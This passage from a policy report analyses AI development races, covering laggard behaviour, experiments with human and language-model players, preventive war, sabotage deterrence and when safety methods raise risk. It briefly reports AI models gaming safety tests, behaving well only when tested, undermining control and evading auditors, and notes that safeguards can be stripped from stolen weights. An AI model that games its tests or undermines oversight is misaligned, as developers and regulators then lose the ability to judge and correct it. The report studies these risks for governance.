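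A laggard can do harm without winning if its experiments are dangerous. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 0.5, as before, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.4 in the limiting case where the higher score always wins. If the risk depended equally on both and neither changed its behaviour, the probability of disaster would be 40%, compared with 20% when only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states also take fewer precautions when the risk is shared, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. These added dangers restore much of the case for giving a laggard a safety method.

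### More competitors

Diffusion can also bring new competitors into a race, and this may matter more than narrowing the gap between existing ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public and e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the average probability of disaster from 42% to 67%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4, the same increase in teams lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a crowded race is less likely to have a weak winner.

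*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, the firms together devote more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

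Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above that number, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to put into precautions. Giving firms computing power or a useful tool might therefore reduce the risk in a concentrated industry but increase it in a crowded one.

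*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related reason why fear may not slow anyone down. In standard investment theory, a firm that might make a costly mistake is better off waiting. But if a catastrophe would be just as bad whichever side caused it, the harm counts equally against moving first and letting the rival move first, so it cancels out. This holds only if the rival will go ahead anyway and be about as careless. If waiting gives either side time to make its system safer, the harm no longer cancels out.

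The effect of the number of competitors is not settled, though. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which it threatens everyone's survival. In that model, the danger appears with just two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless, plausibly because each has a smaller chance of the prize and so less to gain by risking everyone's survival. Polborn is an author of both papers, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions. The 2026 model better fits companies with limited budgets for staff and computing power, which is the situation a holder usually has in mind when it worries about newcomers.

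### How people behaved in a simulated race

Models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do by pairing volunteers in an online game where each ran a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

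The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied shared it. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. A sensible pair would therefore be much more careful in the two riskier versions.

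The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

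They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Participants who chose Safe in one round had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

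The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is more fragile, despite the title. In the regression that supports it best, each step of lead reduces the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices. Without a control for the participant's choice in round one, the p-value for the reduction rises to 0.113. In the regressions without interactions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this result is not significant at the 5% level either.

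One problem is that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so reckless players are over-represented among the leaders. The rules also gave laggards an unusual incentive to choose Unsafe, because a player who lost could not suffer a setback. Those who expected to lose could therefore collect the higher payments without any danger. In a race where everyone shares the harm from an accident, a losing developer would suffer too. So the experiment is a reasonable test of whether people copy a rival's risks, but a poor test of how laggards behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

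### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with language models as players. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. Of the seven models compared with them, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, whereas the human players covered all the patterns the researchers identified.

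The effect of position varied too. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63% when it led and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect this was because players who had already taken risks had moved into the lead, which is also a problem with the human data. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The description of the executive mattered much more than position. Among the models given the full range of descriptions, going from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

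It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but reconstructed the state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven may have done better or worse. The researchers also reran the regression on the human data and obtained almost identical coefficients, which confirms the original arithmetic but adds no new evidence about people.

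These results suggest that if an official used language models to simulate a rival's behaviour, the prediction would mostly reflect the choice of model and the prompt's description of the rival.

### Judging an actual race

Whether a scarce solution or a close race is more dangerous depends mainly on what the laggard would do if it stayed behind. If it would give up or carry on at its own pace, narrowing the gap is dangerous because the leader could otherwise use its advantage to be careful. If it would deploy a system it doesn't understand, keeping the solution scarce is dangerous. The laggard is more likely to take that risk if it thinks losing would be catastrophic, already has a system it could deploy, and still has a realistic chance of winning.

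Scarcity and closeness matter most when cutting corners could decide the race. If success depends on luck, or on many separate steps that no single shortcut can replace, competitors gain little by testing less, however close they are. A holder can judge this by estimating how much sooner a rival would finish if it dropped its safety tests altogether. If the rival would save only a week in a race with years to run, neither scarcity nor closeness is likely to change its behaviour much. But saving a week could decide who wins if two competitors are a week apart and the first to finish takes most of the market.

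The two AI companies that found fast algorithms for 3-SAT within days of each other were probably already in a close race, so sharing one more solution between them would hardly change the gap. Reducing the harm to the loser would improve safety more. So would a believable commitment by one company to go slower, which leads competitors to slow down too in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Releasing the solution to everyone could bring in new competitors, which most of the models predict would make the race more dangerous.

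If a leader is a year ahead of a company that is short of money and computing power, the laggard is unlikely to win even by cutting safety. The leader can therefore keep a scarce capability to itself and spend the time on testing. It would still have reason to share a safety method if the laggard's experiments could harm outsiders.

The case for sharing a scarce solution is strongest when the laggard is a hostile state that is a year behind and has an unfinished system it could use. Even then, sharing without conditions could turn one side's gamble into a close race between two. Stafford and Trager study bargains that trade knowledge for restraint, which might avoid both the gamble and the race.

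The leader's own conduct also helps predict whether rivals will cut safety. If developers copy each other's risks even half as readily as the participants in the experiment seemed to, rivals that see the leader skip tests will soon skip them too. An official who wants to predict how a laggard will react to a new solution could start by checking what the laggard did the last time the leader released something early.

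## Predicting whether a rival state will act first

A state that falls behind in a race may attack the leader's project. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states still fail to agree. To get better terms, they may bluff about their strength or resolve. Or they may face a commitment problem, where a deal would suit both sides but one of them would later have a reason to break it.

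A scarce solution creates a commitment problem if it is about to make its holder much stronger, because no court can enforce a promise not to exploit that strength. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, when the holder can demand more, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen even when the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, so reassurances do little to prevent it.

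### A worked example

Suppose the holder and its rival dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide only after the solution is in use. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

War now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the rival. Later, war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the holder, so the holder would refuse any deal that gave it less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the rival, so the rival prefers war now. Both sides would do better with an even split, which would give each 0.5, than with war now, which gives each 0.4. The holder would promise an even split today, but the rival knows that the holder will have no reason to honour it later.

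In this example, the rival prefers war to even the best later deal whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The fall is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2, so the rival prefers war.

Now suppose that sharing the solution keeps the rival's later chance at 0.45. A later war would then be worth only 0.45 to the holder, so deals worth up to 0.55 to the rival become possible. Any deal that gives the rival at least 0.4 removes its motive to attack. But a holder that can dictate terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, need offer only 0.35, which is what a later war would be worth to the rival. A rival that expects such an offer will still attack. To prevent an attack, sharing therefore has to leave the rival enough bargaining power to get at least 0.4.

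A short lead is much less provocative than a long one, unless the holder can use it to make its advantage permanent. Suppose the two sides divide the prize again each year for ten years, and the rival gets 0.3 of it while the holder leads and 0.5 once it has caught up. A two-year lead leaves the rival with an average of 0.46, which is better than war. A six-year lead leaves it with 0.38, and it would rather fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war in several kinds of commitment problem.

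History suggests that fear of decline rarely leads a state to war by itself. In 1914 some German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But these leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made Germany more willing to gamble but did not cause the war on its own.

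A solution can also create a danger by giving an advantage to whichever side strikes first, even if no later shift in power is expected. Suppose each side would win 65% of the time by striking first and 35% by striking second, and would still lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Each would then need at least 55% of the prize to leave the other alone, so no division would satisfy both. A tool that finds software flaws might create such an advantage if one side could use it to disable the other's networks before anyone fixed the flaws. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, and thinks first-strike advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle.

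### How well the example fits advanced AI

In September 2025 RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published the collection by Kreps and colleagues, whose contributors disagree about where the danger in an AGI race lies. In terms of the example, Fearon doubts that a nuclear-armed rival's prospects would fall far. Karl Mueller thinks the rival's beliefs about its prospects matter more. Sarah Kreps worries that neither side knows the numbers, and Miles Brundage worries that they will change too fast for anyone to respond sensibly.

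Fearon's argument depends on how much damage nuclear war would do. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In the example, if war lowered each side's payoff by 0.6, attacking now would be worth −0.1 to the rival, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. The holder would also gain little from its new strength, because a later war would be worth only 0.2 to it.

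Fearon also doubts that code-breaking would change this. Nuclear forces have to send some orders by encrypted radio, but he expects them to protect those orders, for example by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He is less sure about conventional war. If only one state could disable its opponent's command networks, it might fight much more effectively for a while, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If it is, the solution could matter most in disputes over territory that neither side would risk nuclear war for.

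Mueller is less reassured, because advocates of AGI have told leaders to expect powers such as irresistible cyber weapons, defences that can stop a nuclear attack, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A leader who believed in just one of these might attack over a capability that never arrives. But Mueller adds that China may not want to attack at all. It might let American companies develop the technology first, steal what it can, and try to use the results better.

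Kreps compares the approach to AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in private code and data. She wants rivals to be able to follow each other's progress through published evaluations and signs of how much computing power each side uses. Brundage's argument implies that there may be no time for this. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, but the balance in AI can change within weeks. A state might strike on incomplete information if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

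The editors of the collection suggest that the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage depends partly on whether competition discourages openness. It probably does discourage openness about scarce solutions. Fearon recounts that Japan could not easily correct Russia's low opinion of its forces before the war of 1904, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A holder that proves it can break a rival's code has the same problem, because the proof gives the rival a reason to change the code. Kreps's remedy works better for things that keep their value when rivals know about them, such as data centres.

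### Why racing can defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other states understand this. If so, a rival would see the US project as a threat to its survival and have reason to attack before the project was complete. If the project survived, the United States would have to control a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, and then stop whoever controlled that system from dominating the country.

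Katzke and Futerman allow only three cases in which a rival might hold back. The race might be so close that each side still expects to win. The rival might not grasp the stakes, but that would contradict the case for racing. Or it might not know about the project, though they think a project of this size could not stay secret.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while the other races, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risks of war and loss of control make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back would hold back too. They call this a trust dilemma and think states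 could solve it by verifying that nobody is racing.

Verification may be harder than they expect. They believe inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable and that inspections would expose valuable secrets. Inspectors might notice an enormous data centre but miss a short algorithm that a model running there had found.

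The argument also depends on the decisive advantage that Fearon disputes. If he is right, the case for racing and for attacking is weaker. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at a runaway pace.

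### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each superpower would warn that it will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

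*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a ladder of increasingly serious interventions. States would save their gravest threats for specific activities, such as using a huge fleet of AI systems to design the next generation without human involvement. They would also avoid shielding their own projects so heavily that rivals saw it as an escalation. The authors consider the threat practical because data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

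The critics doubt that such a threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still steer the state towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on protection. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain why a determined state would give up, only how MAIM could slow it.

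David Abecassis, another critic, thinks self-improving AI could advance within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer him by citing projections of months to years. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that the threats do not produce a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. It argues that the resulting uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

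MAIM also has a problem with covert attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it works even if nobody can trace the sabotage, but they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack that looks like an accident can't do that. The same secrecy makes sabotage tempting. If an untraceable attack requires almost no resources, even a small expected loss of power could justify one. Officials should therefore expect sabotage long before they expect war, though the victim's response to sabotage could lead to war.

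### Which solutions could provoke an attack

A rival has a strong reason to attack only if it expects a large and lasting loss, an attack could prevent that loss, and no milder response would. Many scarce solutions do not meet the second condition. Once a laboratory has found a short algorithm, its staff would still know it even if their computers were bombed. The rival would have to strike during the search, when it may not know that there is anything to stop. The run that found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm needed so little computing power that a rival would have had no obvious target.

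These judgements apply the three conditions to rivals with nuclear weapons:

| Solution | Cheaper response for the rival | Likely preventive action |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical result with no practical use | None needed | None |
| Practical code-breaking method | Change codes, use printed keys | Theft; an attack is unlikely outside a crisis |
| Tool that finds software flaws | Repair and isolate systems, build a similar tool | Theft or limited sabotage |
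| Method for controlling advanced AI | Copy it or negotiate for it | Little, unless it removes the last obstacle to a system the rival fears |
| AI that designs its successors without people | Few, if progress is fast | Sabotage; possibly a military strike |
| Reliable way to find submarines or stop missiles | Decoys, other ways to deliver weapons | Sabotage; war is a danger mainly in a crisis |

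An official should start with what the rival believes the solution can do. Speeches that connect the technology with national survival are one warning, but actions that take significant resources are better evidence. If the rival disperses its missiles or keeps more submarines at sea, it probably takes the threat to its deterrent seriously. But those steps also protect the deterrent, so they may reduce the rival's reason to attack.

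Computer intrusions are harder to interpret, because a spy who copies a method could later use the same access to corrupt a training run. Intruders who study power supplies, cooling systems and backups are more likely to be preparing sabotage, since a thief has little use for that information. A holder should be especially careful about revealing a military advantage during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could help turn such a crisis into war.

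Some precautions lower the risk without threatening anyone. Mueller recommends testing one's own facilities for weaknesses, keeping spare capacity so that no single site is worth attacking, and getting better at tracing covert attacks. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate and get more attention than the government does. Officials who expect a rival to catch up within months could also reassure that rival by saying so.

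## Checking whether a safety method would itself raise the risk

A method for controlling AI is a strategic asset because it lets its holder use powerful systems that would otherwise be too unreliable. It can also make everyone less safe if people respond by taking bigger risks. A holder should check for this before sharing the method or relying on it themselves.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its developer intends, usually makes the system more useful as well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers have used it to improve summaries and to make models refuse harmful requests. Such methods are in high demand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and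 colleagues, 2026) describes concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents. A company that removed those concerns could sell agents to customers who now hesitate, and an army could trust agents with more tasks.

Companies therefore have their own reasons to work on alignment. Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that pressure to release new models has led developers to invent better alignment tools. One is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception or sabotage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it takes little effort and barely reduces capability. Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and charities should favour work that prevents large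 accidents without making products much more useful, because companies are likely to neglect it.

### Four ways safety work can backfire

Guest and colleagues think alignment research is extremely valuable, but they describe four problems that could make a particular piece of it harmful.

The relative progress problem is the risk that safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards. A more reliable model brings in more money for training the next one and can help researchers build it. Safety research can also produce ideas for better model designs. The inventors of one technique for handling longer texts credited it partly to interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already looking for better designs on purpose.

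A false sense of security arises when people think a system is safer than it is. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had grasped the object. In 2023, Guest and colleagues called it hypothetical that a model would deliberately behave well to pass its tests. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues regarded behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice, and they wanted tests that still work when a model recognises them.

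If developers use an auditor's score as a target, a model may learn to satisfy the auditor without being as safe outside the audit. This complicates Rinehart's evidence that models from the main laboratories became much better aligned during 2025. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and suggest that developers keep models on their own servers so they can restrict or withdraw them.

The bad principal problem concerns whom the system obeys. A control method would help a government that wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, because the government's AI systems would follow orders more reliably. But if the developer means well but some users don't, better alignment with the developer reduces misuse. Theft can change whom a system obeys. Even in 2023, someone with a language model's weights (its trained parameters) could remove most of its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

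The remaining problem is the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough to benefit society.

### The dangerous valley in numbers

Suppose that deploying a system brings its developer 10 and society 20 in all, including the developer's share. An accident costs the developer 20 and society 200 in all. If the probability of an accident is p, the expected gains are

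developer: 10 − 20p

society: 20 − 200p

The developer will deploy the system if the risk is below 50%, but society gains from deployment only if the risk is below 10%. The valley is the range between those two figures. Whether a safety method does harm depends on the system's risk before and after the method is applied.

| Accident risk before and after the method | Deployed before? | Deployed after? | Society's expected result before | Society's expected result after |
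|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | No | Yes | 0 | −40 |
| 45% to 30% | Yes | Yes | −70 | −40 |
| 60% to 5% | No | Yes | 0 | +10 |

The method in the top row halves the risk but still makes society worse off, because the developer would not have deployed the system without it. If the developer had been willing to deploy at 45%, a smaller reduction would have helped. A holder therefore needs to know what a developer would do without the method, and measuring the method's effect in the laboratory can't show that.

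The same method does good when the developer is racing a rival, even though it does harm when the developer can wait. If the developer expects to lose 4 by letting the rival get ahead, it will deploy at any risk below 70%. It would therefore deploy at 60% risk even without the method, with an expected social loss of 100. Cutting the risk to 30% reduces that loss by 60.

Rules can close the valley. If the developer had to bear 100 of the cost of an accident, it would deploy only when the risk was below 10%, which is the best threshold for society. A regulator could also refuse to license a system with a higher risk. Both remedies work only if somebody can estimate the risk. Guest and colleagues warn that a developer may enter the valley without knowing it, and that the problem can start before deployment, when a developer decides whether to train a system.

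### When risk-taking cancels the gain

In the valley example, the developer only decides whether to deploy. But a developer could also use a safety method to build something more powerful while accepting as much risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation. A well-known but disputed example is that people drive more dangerously in safer cars.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows how far this can go even without a rival. One laboratory takes the amount of safety research, S, as given and chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S). A catastrophe is worth 0 to the laboratory, and surviving is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. The laboratory maximises

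(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

which gives C = S − k whenever S is greater than k. With k = 1, more safety research leads to the following choices:

| Safety research, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

The laboratory is acting in its own interest. As S rises from 1 to 10, its expected payoff rises from 1 to about 4, because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. But others who share the danger may get little of that benefit.

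The last column shows that once the laboratory reaches the limit on capability, it can't convert further safety research into capability, so the research makes everyone safer. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly. By contrast, a driver in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, gains a lot from going slightly faster, and the evidence for risk compensation there seems to be especially strong.

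Robert Trager and four co-authors add competition between companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces their model with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell everyone, yet years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before. In the model, this happens because companies use the discovery to compete by deploying more capable systems.

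Companies stop offsetting a safety gain once they reach a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Reckless companies may already be there, in which case any safety improvement makes their systems safer. Companies that hold back for safety's sake can still increase performance, so only a large safety improvement is sure to lower the total risk. By this reasoning, a holder might do more good by giving a modest safety method to a careless developer than to a careful one. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety method might also lead to technologies that move the boundary outwards, which would let companies offset some of the gain again.

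A safety method can even raise total risk, though Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect under different assumptions, in a model of two states that can deploy a technology early or wait. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle into a safer pattern in which neither uses its most powerful version. If a shared safety method cuts the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% and the example's other settings stay the same, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from less than 10% to about 17%.

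The increase is abrupt partly because the states choose among a few distinct versions, so a small change in risk can make them switch from one to the next. It also depends on the assumption that the states were coordinating on the safest pattern available to them. When enmity is higher, a smaller improvement is enough to reduce the overall risk, because hostile states are more willing to use dangerous versions even without the improvement.

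A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), supports the same conclusion, since two firms can race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is little help here, because a player's unsafe choices raised only that player's own risk of a setback. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have made laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models, but leaves open whether risk compensation in AI is large or small.

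Going by the models, the effect of a new safety method probably depends on what is limiting the developer. If the developer is withholding a finished system because of safety worries, the method may lead to a release. If the limit is cost or computing power, the method is more likely to make the developer's existing plans safer.

### The case for publishing at once

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests. If the United States kept such a method secret, its adversaries would keep using less safe ones and could still lose control of an AI system. Publishing it would make everyone safer, and the United States would keep its lead because, according to the essay, alignment methods do not help anyone train bigger models. The essay also argues that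 openness would attract researchers and let the public check what governments are doing.

A state that publishes a control method can stay ahead in training large models and still lose its lead in models it trusts enough to use, so the claim that publication doesn't reduce a state's lead is too strong. If a rival has a capable system that it can't trust with military planning, the method might be all it needs. The essay concedes that RLHF improves both safety and capability, and proposes removing the details that help capability, or accepting a small loss where that can't be done. But the loss may not be small if unreliability is the main thing holding a rival back.

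In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, sharing a method that halves how much safety slows a team down can double the leader's safety. If the method also lets the team behind close half the gap, the leader ends up no safer than before. The essay's argument therefore works best for purely protective methods, such as monitoring systems and many safety tests, because they don't help the team behind catch up.

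Secrecy also has drawbacks. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that researchers who withhold safety work for fear of speeding up AI miss out on each other's criticism and keep the work from the people who build the most powerful systems. It cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which decided in 2018 to keep most new results private by default. Someone involved later said that the institute had been too cautious about sharing its work.

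A commenter on that essay defends deciding case by case. If an idea will matter only after others discover something it depends on, a researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly afterward. Waiting does little harm in that case, but much more if a developer is already running dangerous systems that the idea would make safer.

### What rivals could share

Even hostile states can share some safety research. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use this case to introduce *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, where they ask whether joint research would advance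 AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a hidden backdoor lets a cheat pass | Easier to share |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | Governments or companies shape the rules to suit themselves | Easier to share |
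| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival builds more capable systems with it or tampers with it | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test reveals sensitive knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Harder to share |

Verification usually confirms a claim someone has already made, so it adds little capability. Protocols are mostly written records of what both sides know. An evaluation can reveal more about how to improve a model, because testers look for ways to get its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

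These judgements are about whole areas, and there are exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in jointly testing models for bias or in sharing general testing software. None of their four areas covers new ways of training a system to obey, which is a large gap for anyone holding a control method. Their questions still apply to such a method: publishing it could advance everyone's systems and help a laggard most, though other people could inspect the code for sabotage.

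The leading companies' behaviour roughly fits this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. He saw no need for an exemption from competition law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Developers also shared their practices for managing AI agents in the Singapore report, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

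Companies give up fairly little by sharing standards and good practice. Bengio and colleagues say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned causes little or no competitive disadvantage, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. A training method that made agents reliable could easily fall under that exception. The companies have kept other valuable methods to themselves, as OpenAI did with o1 and as both OpenAI and Anthropic are doing with their cryptographic discoveries. Their willingness to write standards together is therefore weak evidence that they would share a control method.

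### Publish, share narrowly or hold

A holder can sort its safety methods with five questions:

1. Would the method lead anyone to train or deploy a system that they would otherwise leave alone?
2. How much more useful does it make a system? The holder can compare models trained with and without it on ordinary tasks.
3. Could outsiders tell if it stopped working, especially on a more capable model?
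4. Whom would the recipients' systems obey?
5. How soon would rivals find the method anyway?

Publishing makes sense when a method adds little to a system's usefulness and benefits from outside scrutiny. Ways to verify computing use, formats for reporting incidents and most tests for deception meet both conditions. Publishing also makes sense for a method with some commercial value if developers are already deploying the systems it would make safer and rivals are likely to find it within weeks. The holder would lose a short lead, but accidents would fall immediately.

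Narrow sharing suits a test that contains dangerous knowledge, or a training method that would help a few developers control systems they already run. Guest and colleagues suggest passing such findings only to people working on safeguards, perhaps through government AI safety institutes, but say this will often be the wrong choice because fewer people can then check the work and build on it. Whoever holds the method could partly make up for this by paying outside specialists to try to break it before anyone relies on it.

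A method is worth holding back if it would carry a system into the dangerous valley, or if its most likely user is a government that would use it against its own people. In the worked example, the holder of a method that cuts the risk from 60% to 30% should not share it with developers who are still waiting to deploy, and should not deploy its own system because of it. The holder can reconsider once further work brings the risk below 10%, or once a regulator can block deployments above that level. If a developer decides to deploy at 60% risk anyway, the holder should give it the method.

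## Delaying a solution, alone or by agreement

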